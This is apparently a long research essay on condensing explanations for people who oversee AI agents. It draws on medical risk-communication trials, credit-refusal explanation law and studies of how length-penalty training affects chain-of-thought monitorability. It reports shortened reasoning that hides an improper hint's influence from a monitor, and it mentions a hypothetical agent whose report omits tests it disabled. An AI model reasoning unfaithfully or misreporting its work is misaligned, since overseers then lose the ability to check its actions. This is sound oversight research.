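Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues (2012) didn't find this benefit in a later experiment. In *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information*, they showed 414 Dutch participants 3, 7, 11 or 15 facts about each of three hospitals. At least 97% of every group chose the best hospital. People who saw seven facts understood slightly less than people who saw three, but found the information slightly more useful. The task was probably too easy to show an effect, because one hospital equalled or beat the others on every measure. In the earlier experiment, which compared five facts with nine, the best hospital was also the most expensive, so people had to weigh quality against price.

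Adjuvant!, an online tool for doctors and breast cancer patients, displayed the likely results of four treatment options as stacked bars. In *Simpler Risk Graphics Can Improve Understanding of the Incremental Benefit* (Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2008), 1,619 women saw either this display or a simpler one. The simplest version used rows of icons and showed only two options, hormone therapy with and without chemotherapy. With this version, 77% correctly reported the benefit of adding chemotherapy, compared with 51% for the original. They also answered faster, in a median of 28 seconds instead of 42. Doctors recommended hormone therapy for the kind of tumour in question, so patients who followed that advice had little use for the two omitted options, which did not include it.

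Two years later, the same researchers removed outcomes from the chart instead of treatments. *A demonstration of "less can be more" in risk graphics* (Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2010) compared charts that showed survival and two causes of death with charts that showed only survival. Accuracy rose from 50% to 63%, but interest in adding chemotherapy fell from 50% to 43%, and a second study also found less interest. The researchers call the missing death figures redundant, but readers can only work out total deaths by subtraction, not how many were due to cancer. Since the right choice depends on what a patient values, the experiment can't show whether the change in preferences was an improvement.

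Showing only survival can also make people more likely to choose treatment. *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information* (2021), a systematic review, describes a study of colon cancer in which people who saw only survival curves were more likely to choose preventive surgery over an annual check-up than those who saw mortality curves or both. Whoever decides which outcomes to display can therefore influence the choice without stating anything false.

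A display can sometimes be made easier to read without losing any facts. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* (2020) reports an experiment in which people read four icon charts more accurately when they saw them two at a time instead of all at once. Rearranging an agent's log can likewise make it easier to read while keeping the facts that cutting would remove.

### Facts boxes

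Schwartz and Woloshin developed the drug facts box, a one-page table that shows how often each important outcome occurs with and without a drug. The figures come mainly from the reviews that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes before approving a drug, which typically run to hundreds of pages. The box leaves out most of that material but contains much more than the usual alternatives. Schwartz and Woloshin had earlier found that only 13% of the magazine drug advertisements they studied gave any data on benefits.

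Their box for Abilify, a drug for people whose depression persists on another antidepressant, shows how summaries in words can hide the size of a drug's harms and benefits. The journal articles on its two main trials described it as "well tolerated", although 25% of patients who took it developed akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, compared with 4% on a placebo. On a 60-point depression scale, patients on the drug improved by only three points more than patients on the placebo. The FDA-approved label gave no figure for this benefit and stated only that the drug was superior to a placebo.

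In a randomised trial with 231 people, 68% of those who saw advertisements with facts boxes chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw standard advertisements. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layout, because the boxes also contained more useful information. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, tested layout alone by giving 2,305 people in the UK the same facts about flu vaccines or antibiotics, either in a table or in prose. Table readers answered 79.6% of questions correctly and prose readers 69.7%, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. Both groups felt equally well informed, at about 5.5 on a seven-point scale, so how informed readers felt was a poor guide to how much they had understood.

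Some readers also misjudged the size of the underlying studies, which the boxes didn't give. The boxes expressed risks as "out of 100" or "out of 1,000" people, and about 8% of those who left comments complained that the sample was too small, often because they took 100 or 1,000 to be the number of people studied, when the real samples were larger.

More information can also improve choices. In a trial with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin added a brief explanation to some of the boxes, including a warning that a drug can improve a test result without improving health. With the explanation, 71% chose a cholesterol drug that reduced heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% without it. The share who chose an older drug over an equally effective new one, whose safety was less certain, rose from 34% to 53%. Removing figures would not have helped these readers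 see which ones mattered.

Sources differ on how firmly the evidence supports facts boxes. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (2026), a review co-authored by Woloshin, concludes that they improve understanding and decisions. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* (2023) notes that a guideline on health information could include only two small trials and made no clear recommendation. How to present numbers more generally is also unsettled. Coyle, Gillies and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials*, found only seven relevant studies, with conflicting results, although frequencies and some visual aids looked promising. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* (2024) reports no consensus on which format suits which situation.

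### Fuzzy-trace theory

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed fuzzy-trace theory, which offers one explanation of these results. According to the theory, people form a verbatim memory of the exact words and figures they read, and a separate memory of the gist, which is the meaning they take from them, such as "this drug hardly helps". The verbatim memory fades faster, and adults mostly base their decisions on the gist even when they still remember the figures. Coyle and colleagues describe a study that measured verbatim and gist understanding separately by asking parents to compare two painkillers for a child. Parents showed verbatim understanding by reporting the exact frequency of each risk and benefit, and gist understanding by identifying the main differences between the drugs.

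Brick and colleagues tested their participants' memory after six weeks, and the results fit the theory well. On four questions that required an exact number, the average score was about 0.1 out of 4. People remembered the general picture better, answering about three or four of eight multiple-choice questions correctly, and 77% made the same treatment decision as before. However, people's attitudes before reading anything also predicted their decisions, so stable opinions could explain much of that consistency. Similarly, 76% of the cancer patients in the Australian survey agreed that a 5% risk of complications is low but real, while only 36% recognised it as 50 out of 1,000.

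The trials of words against numbers are strong evidence against replacing a summary's figures with their gist. "Rare" is a writer's gist of a figure such as 0.05%, but readers took it to mean about 10%. Readers may base their decision on the gist and forget the number, but they need the number to form the right gist.

The theory is one explanation for the benefits of fewer facts, but a simple limit on how much information people can use would produce the same results. Zwijnenberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that this limit is about four to six aspects of a choice at once.

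### Overgeneralisation by language models

Language models introduce a related error when they summarise medical research. For example, a trial might find that a drug reduced pain in adults under 65 over six weeks, while the summary states only that the drug reduces pain. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Many of the original texts were medical papers.

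Most of the models produced summaries with broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current models.

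Measures such as MED-OMIT score the facts that a medical summary leaves out, but here the omission also changes the meaning of what remains. Without the age limit and the duration, the summary makes a claim that the trial doesn't support. Yang and colleagues found the same fault in coding agents' reports. Keeping "in adults under 65 over six weeks" would add only seven words.

### From patients to overseers

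The manager who approves the billing agent's work would benefit from some of the same remedies. "A few tests failed" could mean 2 of 212 or 40 of 212, and the exact figure is just as short. A manager who reads that the new code halves rounding errors also needs to know whether they fell from 2 invoices in 1,000 to 1, or from 200 to 100. An engineering manager is also likely to be more comfortable with numbers than many patients are, which weakens the main argument for using words instead.

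A fixed table could also help. A facts box has rows for harms, and a blank row is easier to notice than an omission from ten sentences of free prose. If every work report had a row for tests the agent had disabled, the agent would have to mention the refund tests, leave the row blank or write something false that the manager could check.

The less-is-more experiments are a much weaker guide, because the researchers knew which hospital was better or which statistic they wanted people to understand, so they could remove facts that didn't matter to the task. A patient weighs known risks, but the manager is looking for a fault that nobody may have identified yet, and the detail that would reveal it can look irrelevant to whoever writes the summary. As with the MUSE rules, a manager could answer every question about the billing report correctly and still approve code that breaks refunds.

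The direction of the errors may not carry over either. In the leaflet trials, words made side effects seem more likely than they were, and a manager who made the same mistake would be too cautious. But "well tolerated" made a serious side effect of Abilify sound minor, so the manager can't correct for vague language by assuming it always makes risks seem larger. All these experiments tested people, so they provide no evidence about how an AI monitor interprets a word like "rare".

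Facts boxes also depend on earlier work that an overseer usually doesn't have. Schwartz and Woloshin could choose the right rows because FDA specialists had already spent up to a year examining the trial data. The manager, however, has to judge a five-hour job soon after it ends.

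## Giving only the main reasons: legal duties to explain

When a company uses a model to refuse someone credit, the law often entitles that person to an explanation. Lawmakers and courts in the European Union and the United States have asked for this explanation to be short and true of the model. They have mostly decided how detailed it must be based on what the person might do with it, such as correct a mistake or contest the refusal.

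### The refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with a customer, whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which found that she wasn't creditworthy. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

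CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to provide this information. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more than it already had. It had told her her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this didn't explain how D&B had arrived at the score.

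The information also appeared to be wrong. The score that D&B disclosed to CK indicated very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The explanation was short and easy to follow, but it apparently described a different calculation from the one used to refuse her.

D&B gave CK no further information after losing, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the company had done enough. CK challenged that conclusion in Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked an expert what D&B had to tell her. The expert said D&B had to disclose at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check all this, D&B would also have to list the scores it had produced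 with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

### Understanding and challenging the decision

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The formula on the expert's list, for example, would have been perfectly faithful, but few phone customers could have used it. The ruling makes faithfulness a legal requirement through the words "actually applied", and comprehensibility through the demand for a concise and intelligible form.

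The judges based this standard on the purpose of an explanation. The GDPR gives people subject to fully automated decisions the right to ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome. The CJEU reasoned that people can't use these rights properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the test as whether the explanation enables the person to understand and challenge the decision.

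D&B calculated the score but didn't refuse the contract. The CJEU had already ruled on this kind of arrangement in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under this ruling, producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone.

For credit profiles, the CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. D&B might, for example, have told CK that she would have passed with two more years at her address. This explanation is short and gives her something to dispute if the address record is wrong. But like a LIME explanation, it describes the model only near her case. Often any one of several changes would reverse the same refusal, so a company could mention an innocuous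 one and omit another that would look bad.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to establish that the decision rested on the reasons given. The CJEU did not require this. It pointed instead to her separate right to see her personal data, including the credit profile that the operator used, and told D&B to explain how it reached that result. CK should therefore be able to compare the two ratings, but she can't rerun the calculation.

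### Trade secrets

The CJEU held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had denied access as a rule wherever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU rejected that approach because a country can't decide in advance how to balance these interests in every case.

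This route could preserve part of the expert's list, because a judge could check D&B's explanation against other people's scores without showing those scores to CK. But it is slow: more than five years passed between the 2019 decision and the CJEU's ruling, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

### US credit notices

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender that refuses an application must give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a "specific" statement of the "principal reason(s)". The rule, reproduced in *Reg B adverse action*, excludes explanations such as failing to reach a qualifying score. That explanation would be true of everyone the scoring model turned down, so it would not help any of them.

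The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* does not require a specific number of reasons but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. It cites no research for that figure.

The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered. A lender can't leave out a principal reason just because it looks odd. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without indicating that the period was too short. A US notice therefore has to be sound, but it can be much less complete than the explanation that D&B owes CK.

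### Choosing four reasons from a score

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a scoring model. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose a model awards points for six factors and approves anyone who scores at least 200 in total, and an applicant scores 160.

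| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 54 | 4 | 70 | 20 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 40 | 15 | 43 | 18 |
| Income | 30 | 36 | 6 | 41 | 11 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 22 | 12 | 24 | 14 |
| Time in current job | 14 | 24 | 10 | 26 | 12 |
| Length of credit history | 31 | 26 | −5 | 28 | −3 |
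| Total | 160 | 202 | 42 | 232 | 72 |

When the applicant is compared with people who just passed, the four main reasons are debts, length of residence, time in job and income. When the applicant is compared with all applicants, they are payment history, debts, length of residence and time in job. Payment history is the top reason in the second list but is missing from the first, although the model and the application are the same. An applicant who wants to succeed next time would probably learn more from the comparison with people who just passed, but the lender may use either comparison.

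Both methods rely on each factor having its own points. In many complex models, the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose the lender adopts a new model, also with a pass mark of 200, that deducts 28 points from anyone who both rents their home and changed jobs in the past year. Renting alone costs nothing, and neither does changing jobs alone. For an applicant who would otherwise score 206, the total is

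$$s = 206 - 28\,r\,j,$$

where $r$ is 1 for a renter and 0 for anyone else, and $j$ is 1 for someone who recently changed jobs and 0 otherwise. This applicant has done both, so the score is 178 and the lender refuses the loan.

Suppose the average applicant scores 275 and avoids the penalty. Compared with that average, this applicant loses 20 points for debts, 18 for income, 16 for payment history and 15 for length of credit history. The lender's software must also divide the 28-point penalty between renting and changing jobs. If it splits the penalty equally, each gets 14 points and neither makes the top four, so the notice lists only the other four factors.

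All four factors lowered the score, but raising any one of them to the average would bring the total to at most 198, and the lender would still refuse. If the applicant had changed jobs a little more than a year ago, the score would have been 206 and the lender would have approved the loan. The notice leaves out the job change, which had the largest single effect and may be the easiest to remedy.

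A regulator could argue that the combination was a principal reason and that the lender had to disclose it, but the commentary doesn't mention combinations of factors or how to divide their effect. Even a notice that listed "housing status" and "time in current job" separately would mislead the applicant, who would assume that each had counted against them on its own. The CJEU's suggestion would work better here, because a single sentence would tell the applicant that they could succeed by waiting until a year after the job change.

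### Which US guidance is still in force

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains that lenders who base credit decisions on complex algorithms must still give reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warns lenders not to tick the nearest item on a sample checklist when it wasn't the actual reason. For example, if a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague.

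The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The duties they interpreted remain, because ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary themselves require specific reasons that match the factors actually used. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, considers many of the withdrawn documents still useful and has published advice on how lawyers can use them in litigation (NCLC, 2025).

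Some states are adding their own requirements. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct errors. For a model with hundreds of inputs, this could reveal an error that a notice listing four reasons would leave out. But a list of data doesn't show which items mattered, so customers would still need the main reasons to know where to look first.

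### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, they can ask an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, including credit assessment. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

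Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 isn't limited to solely automated decisions, so it could cover a loan officer who reads a model's score and then decides. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and CK would still have to use the GDPR. For this reason, an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, questions how much Article 86 adds, although it concludes that the right can still be useful.

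It is hard to say when Article 86 starts to apply. The European Commission proposed changes to the Act's timetable in November 2025, and they became law in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027. The general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has formally applied since then because it is in Chapter IX.

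However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 against its credit model until 2 December 2027. The amendment doesn't settle the point, so the right is in force but may be of little practical use before then.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended transitional rules, the Act applies to high-risk systems on the market before the Chapter III date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. On that wording, a private bank that started using a credit model in 2026 and never redesigned it might not owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though its GDPR duties would not change.

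### Can short reasons expose a systematic fault?

The best argument for short reasons is that applicants often know things nobody else does, which lets them catch errors. Someone who is told "missed payments" but has never missed a payment can see that the lender has the wrong information, while an expert with the full model and the same faulty file might not. In its 2023 circular, the CFPB also described the notices as a way to prevent and identify discrimination.

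The notices seem much less suited to detecting discrimination. The loan model described earlier rejects anyone who changed their surname in the past year, which affected 80 of 10,000 applicants. If the bank follows the US rules, each of the 80 receives a notice that gives the surname change as a reason, and any of them can complain that this is absurd. But suppose the model rejected 3,000 people in all. No single notice would show that it approved none of the 80 but about 71% of everyone else. If 70 of the 80 were women, no single notice would show that either.

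A more ordinary reason, such as "rental history", would attract even less suspicion. *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a warning from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. An applicant given that reason can't tell whether rental history stands in for race, just as the misleading surrogates in the bail study gave no sign that the model used race.

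BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) takes a more hopeful view. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues that the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should also govern Article 86, and that explanations should be detailed enough to reveal breaches of the law, which could include biased data, poor validation or a lack of effective human oversight. Consumers would first ask for an explanation and then, if it pointed to a breach, complain to an authority. BEUC cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that what people need to see depends on which right they have. For example, a right to correct errors requires being able to see the errors, while a right against discrimination requires knowing which factors the decision used.

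Kaminski's principle is sound, but BEUC expects too much from a letter to one person. Evidence that a lender's data are biased usually comes from comparing thousands of cases, and including it would probably make the letter too long to meet the CJEU's demand for concision. BEUC also gives no figures on how often explanations lead people to complain or expose such bias. More realistically, a strange or false reason would prompt a complaint, and someone with more access would then investigate.

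### What a regulator needs

EU law already gives authorities that access. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can obtain all the personal data and other information it needs for its work, and its staff have a duty of professional secrecy. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act clarified Article 77, under which bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documentation about AI systems in machine-readable form. These bodies send their requests to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, which must obtain the material from the company if necessary.

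An explanation can be adequate for an applicant but inadequate for a regulator because they are asking different questions. CK wanted to know why D&B had rated her as it did and what she could do about it. A regulator wants to know whether a model treats some group of people wrongly, and can learn very little about that from an accurate account of one refusal. To find the surname rule, the regulator would need the decisions for all 10,000 applicants, and preferably the ability to change a surname record and run the model again.

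Collecting the letters wouldn't always be a good substitute. The letters would reveal the surname rule if the bank had reported it honestly, because 80 people would have received the same unusual reason. The penalty for renters who change jobs would be harder to find, since it would be missing from the letters of applicants with four larger shortfalls. A regulator with the underlying data could compare renters who had recently changed jobs with similar people who hadn't. But the full dataset would be no more useful to CK than the formula.

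In the United States, regulators now have less reason to look for such patterns under federal credit law. A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed all references to an "effects test" from Regulation B, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Under that test, a neutral lending rule could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. The law firm adds that courts may not accept the CFPB's interpretation. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that lenders still can't intentionally use neutral criteria as proxies for prohibited ones, and that they may still be liable for discriminatory effects under state fair lending laws and the federal Fair Housing Act.

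States may therefore take over some of this scrutiny. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reports that state banking regulators have clarified for banks how examiners may assess their AI, including generative AI.

The manager who approves the billing agent's code is closer to the regulator's position than to CK's. A customer who disputes one invoice may need only the rounding rule and the amounts it applied to. The manager is accepting every invoice the code will produce, and neither an accurate explanation of one invoice nor a list of the main reasons for the rounding rule will show which customers the rule overcharges. Layered explanations, which let a reader expand a short account into a longer one, could serve both the customer and the manager, but the manager would still need results from many invoices.

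## Shortening a reasoning model's chain of thought

The billing agent's chain of thought can be far longer than a manager has time to read. It also costs money to generate, because the provider has to run the model once for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. To shorten it, developers can either train the model to reason in fewer tokens or leave the model unchanged and have a second model summarise the reasoning afterwards.

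Summarizing a chain of thought and training a model to write a shorter one carry different risks. A summary leaves the full chain of thought intact, so someone with access can still check it. Training produces a different model that writes only the shorter version, so there is no fuller record to check, and the model's answers may change too. A study of one method is therefore weak evidence about the other, and most of the research concerns training.

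### Rewards for shorter reasoning

Developers train reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on whether the answer is right, training doesn't reward brevity, so developers who want shorter reasoning make the score depend on length too.

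Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three ways of doing this. The simplest, ThinkPrune, cuts off every attempt at a fixed number of tokens and then checks whether what remains contains the right answer. A method called L1 puts a target length $b$ in the prompt and penalises any departure from it, so that a response $y$ with $|y|$ tokens scores

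$$r(y)=\mathbb{1}[y\text{ is correct}]-\alpha\,\big|\,b-|y|\,\big|,$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. The group length penalty has no fixed target and compares attempts at the same problem with each other. If the shortest has $n_{\min}$ tokens and the longest $n_{\max}$, a correct attempt scores

$$r(y_i)=1+\beta\left(\frac12-\frac{|y_i|-n_{\min}}{n_{\max}-n_{\min}}\right),$$

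where $\beta$ is the weight given to length. A wrong attempt can lose points for being long but never gains any for being short.

Suppose a model solves a problem four times, in 400, 600, 800 and 1,200 tokens. With a limit of 1,000, ThinkPrune gives the first three attempts the same score, so it doesn't reward shortening them further. L1 with a target of 600 penalises the 400-token attempt as much as the 800-token one. The group penalty adds $0.5\beta$ to the shortest attempt's score and subtracts the same amount from the longest's, and would do so even if all four were already short.

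### Predicting the model from its reasoning

One test of faithfulness is simulatability, which is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to other questions. Lewis-Lim's team measured it on seven datasets. In one of them, the model reads a patient's details and predicts whether the patient has diabetes. A second language model, the predictor, sees that answer and guesses what the first model will answer for a similar patient, once without the chain of thought and once with it. If the predictor is right in a share $a_{\text{no}}$ of cases without the text and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

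$$\text{NSG}=\frac{a_{\text{cot}}-a_{\text{no}}}{1-a_{\text{no}}}.$$

The gain is the improvement in the predictors' accuracy as a share of the largest improvement possible. For the original Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reading the reasoning raised accuracy from 68.3% to 77.8%. That is 9.5 points out of a possible 31.7, a gain of 29.8%.

The researchers trained three small models on competition maths and tested L1 at three target lengths, giving 15 combinations of model and setting. The gain fell significantly in 11 of them. The table gives five examples and each model's consistency, which is how often it gave its most common answer when asked the same question ten times.

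| Model and method | Cut in length | Gain before and after | Consistency before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, group penalty | 65% | 29.8% → 33.1% | 90.9% → 90.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune | 42% | 29.8% → 29.6% | 90.9% → 91.3% |
| Olmo3-7B, ThinkPrune | 29% | 38.4% → 38.5% | 91.9% → 91.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, group penalty | 75% | 32.7% → 23.0% | 89.1% → 84.9% |
| Olmo3-7B, L1 with a 1,000-token target | about 70% | 38.4% → 21.3% | 91.9% → 84.4% |

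In the first row, a text 65% shorter was slightly more faithful by this measure, so much of what Qwen3-8B originally wrote evidently did not help a reader predict it. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared reasoning that followed the same plan in more or fewer words, and reports that the extra words made almost no difference to accuracy for most reasoning models. Together, these results suggest that cuts like these remove mostly redundant text.

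Where the gain fell, it fell mainly because the model answered less consistently, rather than because of changes in the text. If a model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and "no" otherwise, no predictor can be right about it more than 60% of the time. Across the 15 combinations, changes in the gain correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

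On the diabetes dataset, the original Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and "no" for 99% of the rest, and its reasoning gave glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, at the 1,000-token target, it answered "yes" in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic glucose, about half for those with prediabetic glucose, and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. The gain on this dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8% because the model no longer reliably followed the rule described in its reasoning. Someone checking a single diagnosis might never notice this mismatch, but it would matter much more to someone like the billing manager, who reads an explanation to learn what a system will do in future cases.

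Inconsistency explains more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 combinations where the gain fell, but only about a quarter for Qwen3-4B at the two shorter L1 targets. The reasoning also became less useful for predicting cases where a small change in the input reversed the model's answer, and it was already poor at these before training. For example, the original Olmo3-7B answered "no" for one patient and "yes" for another who differed only in having medium instead of low genetic risk. In its reasoning for the first patient, the model had dismissed genetic risk and based the answer on glucose. All three predictors guessed the second answer correctly without the reasoning and wrongly with it. Training lowered prediction accuracy on cases like this by a further three to eight points in 10 of the 15 combinations. This loss may be more serious than its size suggests, because an overseer looking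 for something like the bank's surname rule needs to know exactly which detail reverses an answer.

### Detecting an improper influence

An overseer may want to know only whether something improper influenced a particular answer. To test whether the chain of thought reveals such influence, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added hints to the model's input. In 150 medical exam questions, the hint was a sentence naming a wrong option as the one most doctors or colleagues favour. In a second test, the model helped a user with a decision, and the hint was information about the user's own preference. A monitor, another language model, read only the chain of thought and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer.

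Scoring the monitor is awkward, because the model might have chosen the hinted option anyway. Suppose it chooses that option 30% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 20 of every 50 hinted answers, or 40%, so a good monitor should flag at least that share. The score used, called g-mean², comes from earlier work by Guan and colleagues (2025). If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the rates without and with the hint, and the monitor flags a share $F$ of the hinted answers, then

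$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1},\qquad \text{TPR}=\min\left(1,\frac{F}{R}\right),\qquad \text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\sqrt{\text{TNR}_0\,\text{TNR}_1}.$$

$\text{TNR}_0$ is the share of responses without a hint that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. $\text{TNR}_1$ is the same share for responses where there is a hint but the model chose another option. In the example, a monitor that flags 30% of hinted answers has a TPR of 0.75. If it also leaves 90% of each of the other two groups unflagged, it scores about 0.68. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. One weakness is that a monitor that flags 40% of the hinted answers gets a TPR of 1 even if it flags the wrong ones.

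Detection scores fell less than prediction scores. When the hint was the user's preference, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, although some texts were 70% shorter. Even the shortest texts tended to begin by summarising the user's profile and relating the answer to it. On the medical questions, most models lost 0.1 or less, but at L1's shortest target, 512 tokens, all three models lost more than 0.2, with Qwen3-4B falling from 0.87 to 0.62.

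The loss depended on how much training had shortened the text relative to the original model, not on its final length. Olmo3-7B at the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

Some of the shortened texts left the hint out. The monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the hint in 6% of its hinted answers before training and in 40% at the 512-token target. In one question, about a teenager with muscle rigidity and a fever after surgery, the hint pointed to the wrong drug. The model chose that drug both before and after training. The original model gave the hint as its reason, while the trained model made a clinical case for the drug without mentioning the hint. Other texts mentioned the hint only as agreeing with a conclusion that the model appeared to have reached on its own. For Qwen3-4B, the share of these texts rose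 from 11% to 37%.

Training sometimes also increased the hints' effect. With Olmo3-7B, the hint that doctors usually choose a certain option raised the chance of that answer by 25 percentage points before training and by 39 after training with the group penalty. These tests are only indirect evidence about the billing agent because none of them involved an agent on a long job. Models small enough for the team to train couldn't complete such jobs reliably.

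### Why the studies disagree

Other researchers have found clearer harm, or no harm. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model. They penalized attempts longer than the median, but only when every attempt at the question was correct. On one set of science questions, the median length fell from 681 tokens to 230. A judge model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability, and the average on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Further training recovered part of the loss. In its shortened reasoning on one multiple-choice question about neural networks, the model wrote that "many are false" and chose the right option without examining the other nine.

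Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite earlier work by MacDermott and colleagues (2025), who found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability. They also cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A model can mention a hint in one sentence, but a complete derivation may take hundreds of tokens. A shortened text can therefore keep the mention of the hint and lose the derivation. A monitor looking for hints would then do well, while a judge of completeness would give the text a lower rating.

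The severity of the cuts also matters. As GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning shrank, its accuracy fell from 50.4% to 44.3% on GPQA-Diamond and from 77.9% to 58.8% on competition maths. This suggests that training had removed reasoning the model needed, not just padding. Qwen3-8B under the group penalty was apparently still losing padding. If so, a developer could treat a fall in accuracy as a warning that the chain of thought is losing needed reasoning, although steady accuracy wouldn't prove that it was intact.

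Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out that a shorter text may also mean only that the model stopped sooner. They compare pairs of runs on the same question at matched reasoning lengths. Early stopping matters to an overseer because the model may skip its final checks, which a model that writes more densely may still include.

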